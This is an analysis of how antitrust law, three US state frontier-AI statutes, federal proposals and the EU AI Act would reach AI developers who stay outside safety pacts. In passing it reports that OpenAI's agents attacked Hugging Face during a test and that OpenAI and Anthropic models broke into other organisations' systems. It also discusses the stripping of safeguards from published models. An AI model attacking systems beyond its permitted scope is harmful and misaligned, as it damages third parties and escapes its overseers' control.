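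A cloud provider acting alone can still choose its customers, for example by serving only developers that test their models for dangerous capabilities. The antitrust risk comes from agreeing with competitors on whom to refuse, although a company with monopoly power faces further limits under Section 2 of the Sherman Act even when it acts alone.

Milder forms of pressure carry less legal risk. If members shared testing tools only with one another, a court would probably apply the rule of reason, because a holdout could build its own. Denying holdouts a safety certificate would be riskier if customers came to insist on one. In *Northwest*, the Court listed the denial of a necessary product certification among the boycotts it had treated as illegal per se. A pact could reduce this risk by certifying any model that passed its tests, whether or not the developer had signed.

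Finally, members might share lists of accounts they suspect of distillation. In 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC said that properly designed sharing of technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns, according to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 exempted such exchanges from antitrust law. But the exemption covers threats to information systems, and it is unclear whether a distiller who pays for a model's answers and trains on them poses such a threat.

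How the members use the list matters more. If each company investigates the accounts and makes its own decision, the list is only a warning. If they all agree to block every account on it, the list serves the same purpose as the Guild's red cards, and showing that distillers had broken the terms of service wouldn't be enough to justify the agreement. Even so, a blocked developer might have trouble showing that it needed the members' models to compete, particularly if it could learn from open-weight ones. A court would then be more likely to apply the rule of reason. The members should also leave prices and sales data off the list, because competitors can use them to coordinate.

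### What the 1984 Act protects

Congress passed the National Cooperative Research Act in 1984, after supporters argued that the threat of antitrust suits was holding back American technology. In 1993 Congress extended the law to joint production and renamed it the National Cooperative Research and Production Act. In 2004 it extended the law to organisations that develop technical standards.

Under the Act, courts must judge a qualifying joint venture or standards organisation by the rule of reason and can't condemn it per se, though participants can still lose under that test. Participants that notify the Justice Department and the FTC can limit any damages to the plaintiff's actual losses, instead of three times that amount. They may also recover their legal fees if they win.

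Felstead thinks the Act would probably cover AI companies that jointly designed safety tests or exchanged technical benchmarks. But it excludes several activities:

- agreements that restrict what the participants market, distribute or provide, with some exceptions
- agreements that divide a market between competitors
- exchanges of information about prices, costs or sales that the venture doesn't reasonably need

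The Act wouldn't protect members that refuse cloud service to a firm, because the refusal restricts what they provide. It might protect joint research on detecting distillation, but probably not a promise to block the accounts that the research identified. Felstead doubts that the Act covers development pauses either, because it excludes restrictions on output. The members could reply that they were limiting training and not sales, although limiting training also prevents them from selling the models they would have trained.

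Felstead suggests amending the Act to allow pauses under a transparent, time-limited and reviewable process, with narrow safety triggers. This would make it safer for members to slow down together, but a firm that stays out would be as free as before.

### What an exemption would change

The companies want more than the 1984 Act gives them. According to Miller, Amodei's essay proposing pacing asked for an antitrust waiver so that competing laboratories could discuss joint limits on the speed of development. AI companies have since asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown, Law360 reports in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Earlier in 2026, senators tried to add a narrower exemption to the annual defence bill (Gold, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, 2026). The companies may have a harder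 time in January, when Democrats take control of both houses. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes the Democrats as eager to investigate the industry.

An antitrust exemption would protect the companies that made the agreement from antitrust liability, but it would not bind a firm that stays out. How much pressure they could apply to that firm would depend on what the exemption covered. The Law Reform Institute has drafted one for companies that exchange information or assistance to prevent, investigate or mitigate a "frontier model risk". It could cover a shared list of suspected distillers if Congress treated distillation as such a risk. It would be hard to read it as covering a joint slowdown, and harder still a refusal of cloud service.

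A broader antitrust exemption from Congress could in effect let the members coerce a holdout into joining by cutting off the computing power it needs. The holdout would still have no legal duty to join, but it might have no other way to stay in business, and it could no longer sue the members under antitrust law.

Federal securities law gave the New York Stock Exchange this kind of power, allowing it to regulate itself and limit dealings with outsiders. In *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963), which the Court discussed in *Northwest*, the exchange had ordered its members to disconnect their direct telephone lines to a nonmember broker. The Court held that Congress couldn't have meant the exchange to act unfairly, and that the exchange should have given the broker notice and a hearing. If Congress gave an AI pact similar power, courts might well require similar safeguards.

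A government-run process could take the weaker form of agency guidance. The Justice Department can issue a business review letter, in which it tells companies how it would respond to a proposed collaboration. It and the FTC could also replace the guidelines on cooperation between competitors that they withdrew in December 2024. Those guidelines included "safety zones" for collaborations that were very unlikely to harm competition, for example when the participants held no more than 20% of a market. The leading AI laboratories would probably have been too large to benefit. Guidance doesn't stop states or private plaintiffs from suing, although a judge may find it persuasive.

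A legal duty to pause would be stronger. Companies that slowed down because a law required it would not violate antitrust law, and the law could apply equally to a domestic firm that had refused to join the pact. Anthropic's draft federal bill partly does this. The Commerce Department, supported by an independent evaluator's assessment, could ask a federal court to block a model with dangerous capabilities and insufficient safeguards, whether or not its developer belonged to a pact. But the bill did not include Amodei's pacing proposal. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, said the company was still working out whether and how to turn such new ideas into policy (thezvi, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*).

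### The case against an exemption

Antitrust officials from both the Trump and Biden administrations doubt that the companies need an antitrust exemption. Andrew Ferguson, the current FTC chairman, said that regulation plus an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", using business slang for building barriers that keep competitors out. Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, thought existing law could allow cooperation on safety and offered to meet any laboratory with a concern. Jonathan Kanter, who headed the division under President Biden, argued that companies don't need to coordinate to make safe products, and that antitrust law doesn't prohibit legitimate cooperation on safety, so no exemption is needed.

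Kanter's argument works well for joint testing and sharing information about threats. It is less convincing for a slowdown, which antitrust law may well prohibit. Anthropic's six-week delay needed no agreement, but voluntary delays by single companies probably won't add up to the extra year or two that Amodei hopes for. That supports either an antitrust exemption or a law, and a law would also reach firms that stay out.

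Most of the antitrust experts quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also opposed an exemption, though several wanted guidance from the agencies. One warned that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards "under color of safety justifications". Another cited *Professional Engineers* and argued that agencies should not weigh harm to competition against other social benefits, because they lack the expertise and would face demands to accept many other excuses once they accepted safety. A third preferred regulation in advance, arguing that the major developers had shown they lacked the incentive to make AI safe by themselves.

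The broader the exemption, the greater the danger of abuse. Companies that only exchange test results have little power over a rival. If they could also withhold computing power, they would be deciding both what counts as safe and which of their competitors may keep working. A regulator could make the same decisions badly, but it wouldn't profit from excluding a firm, and the firm could challenge the decision in court.

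### European competition law

EU law also forbids agreements that restrict competition, but Article 101(3) of the treaty makes an exception for those that improve production or promote technical or economic progress. To qualify, an agreement must also give consumers a fair share of the benefit, impose only indispensable restrictions, and not eliminate competition in a substantial part of the market. This exception gives companies a clearer basis than American law does for arguing that safer models are better products.

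A pact to slow development may not qualify for an exemption from EU competition law. Under the EU regulation on joint research, which Felstead quotes, consumers are expected to benefit from new products and quicker launches, and a slowdown would delay launches. A refusal to sell cloud services to non-signatories would be even less likely to qualify. An exemption from the US Congress wouldn't solve either problem, because it has no effect on European law, and companies that operate in both markets would have to comply with both sets of laws.

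## American statutes and the developers they miss

Three American states now legally require part of what the White House Accord's signatories only promised. California enacted SB 53 in September 2025, New York enacted the RAISE Act that December and later amended it, and Illinois enacted SB 315 in July 2026. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) describes the three laws as essentially a national framework, since Congress has not passed one.

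The acts share most of their wording. Each defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model whose training used more than 10²⁶ FLOP, ten times the EU's threshold. The total includes compute from the original training run and from any fine-tuning or other major changes the developer makes later. Anyone who trains such a model, or starts to, is a "frontier developer". If the developer and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, it is a "large frontier developer" and has extra duties.

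The table below is based on the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* and AGORA's archive copy of the California law, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The California start date comes from DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025), and the Illinois penalties come from Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* (2026).

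| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | 10²⁶ FLOP | 10²⁶ FLOP | 10²⁶ FLOP |
| Revenue test for extra duties | $500 million | $500 million | $500 million |
| Stated link to the state | None | Model developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York | Filing duty applies to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in Illinois |
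| Exemption for open-weight or foreign developers | None | None | None |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes, from 2028 |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; safety framework and audit from 2028 |

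Every frontier developer must publish a short transparency report when it releases a model, covering matters such as intended uses and restrictions. It must also report serious incidents, for example if it loses control of a model and someone is hurt. It may not mislead anyone about catastrophic risk, which the acts define as the risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful supervision, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

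A large frontier developer must also publish and follow a safety framework that explains how it assesses and reduces these risks. It must send the state summaries, normally every three months, of any assessment of the risks from using its models internally. New York and Illinois also require it to file a statement identifying its owners and contacts before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model there.

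The main penalties apply only to large developers. A startup with little revenue that trains a frontier model has to publish a transparency report and report incidents, but the acts set no civil penalty for failing to do so. New York's law was originally stricter. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, the amendment defined large developers by revenue instead of computing, and cut the maximum penalties from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million.

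### What a domestic company can no longer refuse

Microsoft, Amazon and Thinking Machines did not sign the White House Accord, but these states' laws still apply to any of them that trains a model above the threshold and offers it there. A company can leave a pact at any time, but it can escape New York's law only by keeping its frontier models out of the state, not by moving its headquarters to Texas.

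The laws also make some voluntary promises enforceable. Most leading laboratories had already published safety frameworks, but California's legislature found that not all developers were reporting consistently. Under SB 53, a court can fine a large developer that breaks its own framework, at the request of the state's attorney general. The act also protects employees who work on catastrophic risks if they report a serious danger or a violation to the authorities. Such reports can alert the state to breaches that a company would rather hide, whereas the members of a pact have to set up their own way of learning about them.

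Illinois adds an outside audit. Neither the auditor nor the company may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the result. The clauses newspapers quoted from the Accord contain no such rules. But the auditor checks whether the company has complied with the act, not whether its model is safe.

A company still writes its own framework and can weaken it later. SB 53 was already in force when Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause in February 2026, and the act does not forbid such a change. A large developer only has to publish the new version of its framework, with its reasons, within 30 days. None of the three acts limits how fast a company may train its next model or lets an official stop a dangerous one.

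Anthropic supported all three acts as transparency laws. Amodei explained in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew exactly what form the risks would take, so detailed rules might have created useless paperwork and missed the real dangers, while disclosure would provide evidence for better laws later. By June 2026 he thought the risks were clear enough to justify mandatory testing and a government power to block models.

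The penalties are too small to force much restraint. A $1 million penalty is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that takes in $500 million, and the largest laboratories take in many times that. Even so, companies seem willing to comply. Crowell & Moring reports that OpenAI endorsed the Illinois bill and, on the day the state's House passed it, published a governance framework designed to match all three laws. This is some evidence that the laws influenced a large domestic developer, though it was already doing most of what they required.

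### Foreign developers and published weights

None of the acts exempts foreign companies. Crowell & Moring concludes that they cover any developer whose models are accessible to users in the three states, which in practice means every major frontier developer in the world. New York's text supports this reading most clearly, because it refers to models deployed or operating in the state. SB 53 doesn't specify what link to California it requires, so courts may have to decide.

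Publishing weights doesn't exempt a developer either. The acts define "deploy" as making a model available to others for "use, modification, copying, or combination with other software". People who download weights can do all of these. An open-weight developer above the threshold therefore has to publish its transparency report no later than the day it releases the model.

The laws do little after a developer releases a model's weights. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that companies which only host, license or build on another developer's model are not frontier developers under the RAISE Act. If an American cloud company offers a Chinese open-weight model to customers in New York, the main duties remain with the Chinese developer.

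A team that removes a published model's safeguards probably falls outside these laws too. Its altered copy may still count as a frontier model, because the definition includes the original training run. But California and New York define a frontier developer as someone who has used, or intends to use, computing power above the threshold. Removing safeguards takes only a tiny fraction of that, so an altered frontier model might circulate with nobody responsible for it.

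The New York and Illinois laws may also exclude governments' own laboratories, because both define a "person" with a list that ends in "any other nongovernmental organization". Either act would therefore be hard to apply to a model that a foreign army trained for itself, even if someone operated it in New York or Illinois.

### DeepSeek-V3 and the compute threshold

Most foreign developers may never need these arguments, because their models are below the threshold. DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, is a good example. It contains 671 billion parameters but uses only about 37 billion of them, its active parameters, to process each token. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the usual rule of six operations per active parameter per token, its training compute was

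6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

The state threshold is about 30 times higher. The rule gives only an estimate and leaves out fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which the acts count. But to reach 10²⁶ FLOP, DeepSeek would have had to use about 29 times as much computing on this later training as on the original run. The model is clearly outside all three laws, though people in all three states can download it.

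A much larger successor could also fall below the American threshold. If DeepSeek tripled both the active parameters and the training text, training would take nine times as much computing, or about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. This would exceed the EU's threshold but still be less than a third of the American one. A model with as many active parameters as V3 would have to train on about 450 trillion tokens to reach the American threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP.

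The acts apply the revenue test only to developers above the compute threshold, so it does not apply to DeepSeek for V3. If DeepSeek did cross that threshold, the revenue of High-Flyer, a hedge fund its founder also controls, would probably count toward the $500 million. The same rule would make a laboratory inside a large group such as Alibaba a large developer from the start. An independent company that gives its models away is more likely to fall below the revenue threshold and escape the main penalties, however capable its models are.

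Distillation makes the gap worse, because the acts do not mention the computing another company used to train the stronger model that a developer copied. Officials would also have trouble checking a foreign developer's figures. Anyone can count the parameters in a published model, but the figure for training text usually comes from the developer.

California's legislature anticipated part of this problem when it warned in SB 53's findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may someday pose catastrophic risks and require further legislation. From January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to change the act's definitions, though only the legislature can amend the act. The department must consider whether outsiders can verify that a model is covered.

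Lowering the threshold would cover many more companies. Only a handful of models exceeded 10²⁶ FLOP in July 2026, according to Crowell & Moring, but analysts expected about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. A threshold low enough to cover DeepSeek-V3 would also cover many less dangerous models, unless the law used another test to exclude them.

In June 2026, Anthropic proposed a draft framework for a federal law. It would cover developers that train models above 10²⁵ FLOP and either earn more than $500 million from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. The spending test would catch a well-funded laboratory with little revenue, which can avoid the state laws' heavier duties. The framework would not cover DeepSeek-V3, which was trained with about a third of the required computing. Anthropic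 expected dangerous models to need less computing over time, and it suggested reviewing the limits at least once a year and eventually replacing them with capability tests.

### Enforcing a state law against an absent company

Suppose a Chinese developer exceeds both thresholds, has no offices or property in the United States, and files nothing in New York. The state's attorney general could sue for a penalty, but would first have to show that the court has personal jurisdiction, or power over the defendant.

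Since *International Shoe v. Washington* (1945), the U.S. Supreme Court has required an out-of-state defendant to have "minimum contacts" with a state before being sued there. Selling subscriptions to New Yorkers would probably meet that test, but posting weights on a website open to the whole world might not. In *J. McIntyre Machinery v. Nicastro* (2011), a New Jersey worker had hurt his hand in a machine made by an English company that sold in the United States through a distributor. The Court ruled that he couldn't sue the company in New Jersey because there was too little evidence that it had aimed its business at that state. A developer that publishes a model for everyone could likewise argue that it hasn't aimed anything at New York, even if the text of the RAISE Act covers the model.

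The attorney general would then have to deliver the court papers. The usual route under the Hague Service Convention is through a central authority in the defendant's country. China has joined the convention but objects to service by post, and any member can refuse a request it believes would infringe its sovereignty or security. The convention covers only "civil or commercial" matters, and countries disagree about whether a government's suit for a penalty counts as one. If the developer had an American subsidiary, the attorney general might be able to serve the papers there and avoid the convention.

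A developer that ignored the suit would probably lose by default. But unless New York found American property to seize, such as money an app store owed the developer, it would be in much the same position as Ofcom with 4chan. Courts in many countries, including the United States, generally refuse to enforce another government's fines.

The act gives the state no express power to block the developer's service, a power some market regulators have. The extra penalty for not filing a disclosure statement is only $1,000 a day, or about $365,000 a year. It applies to "any person" who deploys or operates a model without the required filing, so New York might try to use it against an American company hosting the model. The host could reply that only large frontier developers have to file. The state will also publish a list of developers that have filed, which might lead cautious customers to avoid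 the others.

A federal law would make it easier to establish jurisdiction over a foreign company, because a federal court hearing a claim under federal law can consider the company's contacts with the whole country instead of one state. But it would not make China more willing to deliver the court papers or collect any money the court awards.

### Federal proposals in late 2026

The five principles that Amodei proposed in November would go much further than the state laws. The Spanish-language technology site Diario TI summarises them as follows:

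- Companies would assess alignment, monitoring and security whenever they began to train a new frontier model or use one internally, as well as when they released it.
- Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test models for dangers in biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and national security. Regulators could block the release, training or internal use of a model that posed an unacceptable risk.
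- Every frontier company would have to accept embedded evaluators.
- For an initial 60 to 90 days, a company could not use a much more capable new model to advance its next frontier models, except in safety work. An agency could extend the wait.
- An agency would set capability thresholds and could stop a company from training or deploying a model beyond them unless its safeguards had improved as well.

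An American company with a frontier model could not opt out of any of this. Because the last principle is based on capability rather than a cap on computing power, it could in principle cover an efficiently trained model that the state laws miss. But Amodei's outline does not give values for the thresholds.

Deciding whether a model has crossed a capability threshold may be the hardest part. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield, of the AI Futures Project, argue that judging models one by one is bound to fail because nobody knows how to reliably determine a model's potential dangers. They fear that companies would continue dangerous work with official approval, according to Common Dreams (2026). The objection is also serious for a law meant to reach outsiders, which would miss any dangerous model whose abilities the tests failed to reveal. A compute threshold is cruder, but it doesn't depend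 on finding every dangerous ability.

A federal regulator could not stop a Chinese company from training a model in China. Amodei would instead try to limit foreign developers by blocking shipments of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, cutting off remote access from China to data centres, and tightening measures against distillation, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). He believes these controls would preserve the American lead and give companies time to work more carefully. Trump, by contrast, warns that China could catch up if American rules are too strict.

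As Diario TI and InfoCom describe them, the five principles include no special rule for open weights. The power to block a release would matter a great deal for an American open-weight developer, because a regulator can't recall a model after publication. The developer would also have to wait up to 90 days before using the model to build a successor. This waiting period would do little unless the law also delayed publication, because competitors abroad could download the weights and start building their own successors immediately.

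Some critics think the waiting period is too short even for the companies it covers. Andrew Yoon, head of research at the safety organisation CivAI, argued that nothing in the proposal would stop AI progress from accelerating dramatically. Amodei rejects a complete halt partly because an American law can't reach every developer. "We must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first," he wrote.

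OpenAI's proposal of the same day would leave out more developers. According to Diario TI, companies would agree on standards among themselves, so a Chinese laboratory or an open-weight developer would be bound only if it joined.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September, would permanently outlaw AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities and pause advanced AI development until comprehensive federal rules are in place. It would restrict domestic companies much more than Amodei's plan would, including those that intended to publish their models' weights. But a domestic pause would not by itself stop a laboratory in China. If that laboratory published a superintelligent model, American officials would also need a rule against downloading or running it, and a way to find people who did.

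Unpassed bills lapse when a new Congress meets in January 2027, so Sanders and Casar would have to introduce theirs again. Amodei has offered principles but no bill. The federal draft that Anthropic's lobbyists promoted in October was much weaker, according to Charlie Bullock of the policy organisation LawAI. It would have overridden some state AI laws and let the government block models only when catastrophic harm was imminent. Bullock therefore doubts that the company will campaign for what its chief executive now recommends, but Amodei says it will be one of his top priorities.

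A federal law could reduce coverage if it overrode the state laws and applied to fewer companies. SB 53 expressly gives way to federal law where the two conflict. Amodei now wants federal rules to be a minimum, which would leave California free to lower its compute threshold or add duties for smaller developers. In December 2025 a White House executive order told the Federal Communications Commission to consider a reporting standard that would override state laws, but Crowell & Moring doubts whether the commission could do this without clear authority from Congress. If the commission succeeded, American laboratories could lose their current duties, while the developer of DeepSeek-V3 would lose none, because the state laws never applied to that model.

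## The EU AI Act and its voluntary code

The European Union's AI Act sets duties for companies that offer general-purpose AI models in the EU, wherever those companies are based. These models, such as the ones behind chatbots, can do many kinds of task. Companies may sign a voluntary code of practice, which gives them a ready-made way to show that they comply. Companies that decline to sign must still obey the Act.

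### Which developers the Act covers

The EU AI Act applies to any provider that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the provider is based (*Article 2*). A provider is a person, company or public body that develops a model, or has someone else develop it, and offers it under its own name, "whether for payment or free of charge". Placing a model on the market means making it available there for the first time.

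The Act clearly covers a Chinese company that sells access to its model in Germany. It probably also covers one that only gives its weights away, because the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) count uploading a model to a public repository as placing it on the market. A company that hopes to earn money from its models would struggle to argue that such a release is non-commercial and therefore outside the Act. An American state court, by contrast, might require evidence that the developer had aimed its business at that state.

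The Act covers unreleased models less fully. Article 2 excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, internal use can count as placing a model on the market only if it is essential to a product or service for others, or affects people's rights in the EU. A laboratory that used a new model only to speed up its own research might therefore fall outside the Act, although this is the use Amodei most wants to slow.

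OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during such a test. The New York Times concluded that the law was unclear on the attack, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026). Article 2 keeps testing "in real world conditions" within the Act, but the phrase refers to planned trials outside the laboratory, and nobody planned this one. Henna Virkkunen, the EU commissioner responsible for technology, maintains that the rules cover a model's whole life cycle, according to Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026).

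### Open-source models and systemic risk

The Act imposes its most demanding duties on providers of models with "systemic risk", the risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) gives as examples help with biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of human control. Providers of open-source models have fewer duties than others unless their model poses a systemic risk. The table combines the list in Hogan Lovells' *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models* (2024) with the exemption in Article 54, which the German consultancy DATUREX reproduces.

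| Duty | Other models without systemic risk | Open-source models without systemic risk | All models with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for regulators | Yes | No | Yes |
| Information for companies that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| Copyright policy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Public summary of training content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Representative in the EU, if the provider is based outside it | Yes | No | Yes |
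| Safety testing, risk reduction, incident reports and cybersecurity | No | No | Yes |

An open-weight model counts as open-source only if its licence lets people use, modify and redistribute it, and its developer publishes the weights and information about the model's architecture and use. Under the Commission's guidelines, a licence that forbids commercial use, or makes very large users ask for separate permission, doesn't qualify.

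The Act presumes that a model above 10²⁵ FLOP poses systemic risk. The provider must notify the Commission, the EU's executive body, within two weeks of crossing the threshold, but it can try to show that its model is not dangerous enough to qualify.

The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, using criteria such as its number of users, scalability and access to tools, according to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024). Efficient models like DeepSeek-V3 could be designated this way. DeepSeek-V3 is below both the EU and American thresholds, but the Commission could designate it if it had evidence that the model was as capable as those above the EU threshold.

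Pinsent Masons' *EU AI Act rules on GPAI models under DeepSeek review* reported that DeepSeek's success in early 2025 also led EU officials to consider changing the threshold. Designating individual models is more precise than lowering the threshold, but officials have to notice each dangerous model and justify designating it, and thousands of people may have downloaded it by then.

Developers of older models also have more time. The duties began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission can enforce them for models already on the market only from August 2027, according to SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). DeepSeek benefits from this delay for V3, which it released before the duties began.

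### When someone who alters a model becomes its provider

Most people who alter a published model don't become providers. The Commission's guidelines suggest treating someone who modifies a model as the provider of the new version if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. If they can't find out or estimate the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for a model with systemic risk, or a third of 10²³ FLOP for other general-purpose models. Those who do become providers have documentation duties only for what they changed.

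A third of 10²⁵ FLOP is about 3.3 × 10²⁴, roughly what DeepSeek used to train the whole of V3. Removing safeguards takes far less. If someone fine-tuned V3 on 100 examples of 1,000 tokens each, the usual rule gives

6 × (37 × 10⁹) × 10⁵ ≈ 2.2 × 10¹⁶ FLOP,

about 50 million times less than a third of V3's training compute. A team that strips a frontier model of its refusals and publishes the result therefore has none of the duties of a model provider.

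The test protects the many small companies that adapt models for harmless purposes, most of which could never document how someone else trained the original. But it measures a change by the compute used, which has little to do with how dangerous the change is. The Act partly makes up for this by requiring the original developer of a model that poses a systemic risk to assess and reduce the risks that may come from the model's use. These should include the risk that someone will remove its safeguards.

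### Who signed the Code of Practice

Independent experts drafted the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice in consultation with companies and other groups, and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, the last of which concerns only providers of models with systemic risk. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* says signatories will have less paperwork and more legal certainty than companies that prove compliance in other ways.

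Some 26 companies were among the first to sign the Code (Kroet, 2025). In September 2026, the Commission's list had 21 full signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Microsoft and Amazon signed the Code but not the White House Accord. Meta and Nvidia signed only the Accord, and DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Z.AI signed neither.

Meta publicly refused to sign the Code in July 2025. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. The Code describes itself as guidance that helps providers meet existing obligations "without creating new ones", as quoted in Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission Publishes Its Code of Practice for General Purpose AI*.

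The rules on outside testing suggest that Meta was at least partly right. Article 55 of the Act requires providers to test models with systemic risk but doesn't require them to use outside testers, whereas the Code does, with some exceptions. Yet in November 2026 Virkkunen described testing by external experts as an obligation under the Act, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). If the Commission uses the Code to interpret the Act, Meta may have to meet the Code's standard even though it hasn't signed the Code.

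xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. For transparency and copyright, it has to show by "alternative adequate means" that it complies with the Act. A company that signs nothing has to do this for all its duties. The guidelines expect it to explain how its measures compare with the Code's, and warn that it may receive more requests for information. It also loses a possible advantage if it breaks the law, because the Commission must take commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine.

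Refusing to sign the Code therefore gives a developer much less advantage over competitors than refusing to join an ordinary pact. But signing does not guarantee good conduct. OpenAI and Anthropic had both signed the Code before their models broke into other organisations' systems.

### Enforcing the Act against a Chinese open-weight developer

If a Chinese developer publishes the weights of a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, it does not qualify for the open-source exemptions. It must therefore appoint an authorised representative in the EU by written mandate, as SpringLex's *Article 54 Authorised representatives of providers of general-purpose AI models* sets out. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, can then deal with the representative instead of the developer.

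*Article 54* of the EU AI Act requires a developer's EU representative to resign if it has reason to think that the developer is breaking the rules, and to immediately tell the AI Office why. Officials then learn of a problem, but they may also lose their only contact for the developer in the EU.

The AI Office would normally begin with a request for information under Article 91. The request must state its legal basis, set a deadline, and warn of fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. A developer with paying customers in the EU has good reason to answer. Officials can also write to the offices in China of a developer that has only published files and never appointed a representative, but they have little to threaten it with if it ignores them.

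If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself under Article 92. It can demand access to a hosted model and its source code, and a provider that refuses risks a fine. Published weights make the evaluation easier, because officials can download the model and test it without the developer's help. But they can't tell from the weights how the developer collected its training data, how much computing it used, or whether it tested the model before release. They also need skilled staff and enough hardware to run a very large model.

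Under *Article 93*, the European Commission can then request that the provider fix its breaches, reduce a serious systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It may hold talks with the provider first and can make any resulting promises binding. A developer with a hosted service can stop serving European customers, and the Commission can check that it has, but a developer that has only published files can do no more than stop offering them itself.

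Article 93 applies to providers, and a website or cloud company that hosts someone else's model usually isn't one. Article 2 also preserves hosts' protection under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. That law generally doesn't make a host liable for illegal material until the host knows about it, but the host must then act quickly to remove it. Officials could notify hosts that they had ordered a model's withdrawal and argue that the remaining copies were illegal. This might work against large platforms with business in the EU, though a court would first have to accept that the files counted as illegal content.

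Article 101 allows the Commission to fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million limit applies to companies with a turnover below €500 million, while a company with a turnover of €20 billion could face a fine of up to €600 million. Both limits are far above the American states' penalties.

The Commission can enforce a fine through national courts anywhere in the EU, so it could seize a developer's European property or bank accounts. Chinese courts have no duty to help enforce the fine. A developer without property or customers in the EU could ignore it, as 4chan ignored Ofcom's. The Commission couldn't collect from the developer's representative either, because Article 101 allows fines only on providers.

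### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission gained the power to enforce these rules on 2 August 2026. The AI Office sent its first requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler, a lawyer who represents providers, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Wright (2026) gives the same date in *AI Round-Up*. Mondaq gives 29 August, which fell on the weekend when Virkkunen announced the requests online.

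Virkkunen said about 10 companies with the most advanced models received questions about safety, and about 20 received questions about copyright and training data, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*. The Commission at first refused to name the companies or their countries, Boursorama's *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026) reported.

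In October, Virkkunen confirmed that the Commission had written to OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies, which she didn't name. Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) describes the requests to the Chinese companies as binding, but it is unclear whether she had asked them about safety or only about copyright. Arab 48 reported two days later that the Commission was reviewing replies from more than 30 companies. That is about as many as it had written to, so at least some of the Chinese companies had probably answered.

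Mätzler says that the AI Office expected providers to have appointed a representative by then. The public can't tell whether any Chinese developer has done so, because a representative must show its mandate to the AI Office on request but doesn't have to publish it. Developers don't need a representative if their models are open-source and pose no systemic risk.

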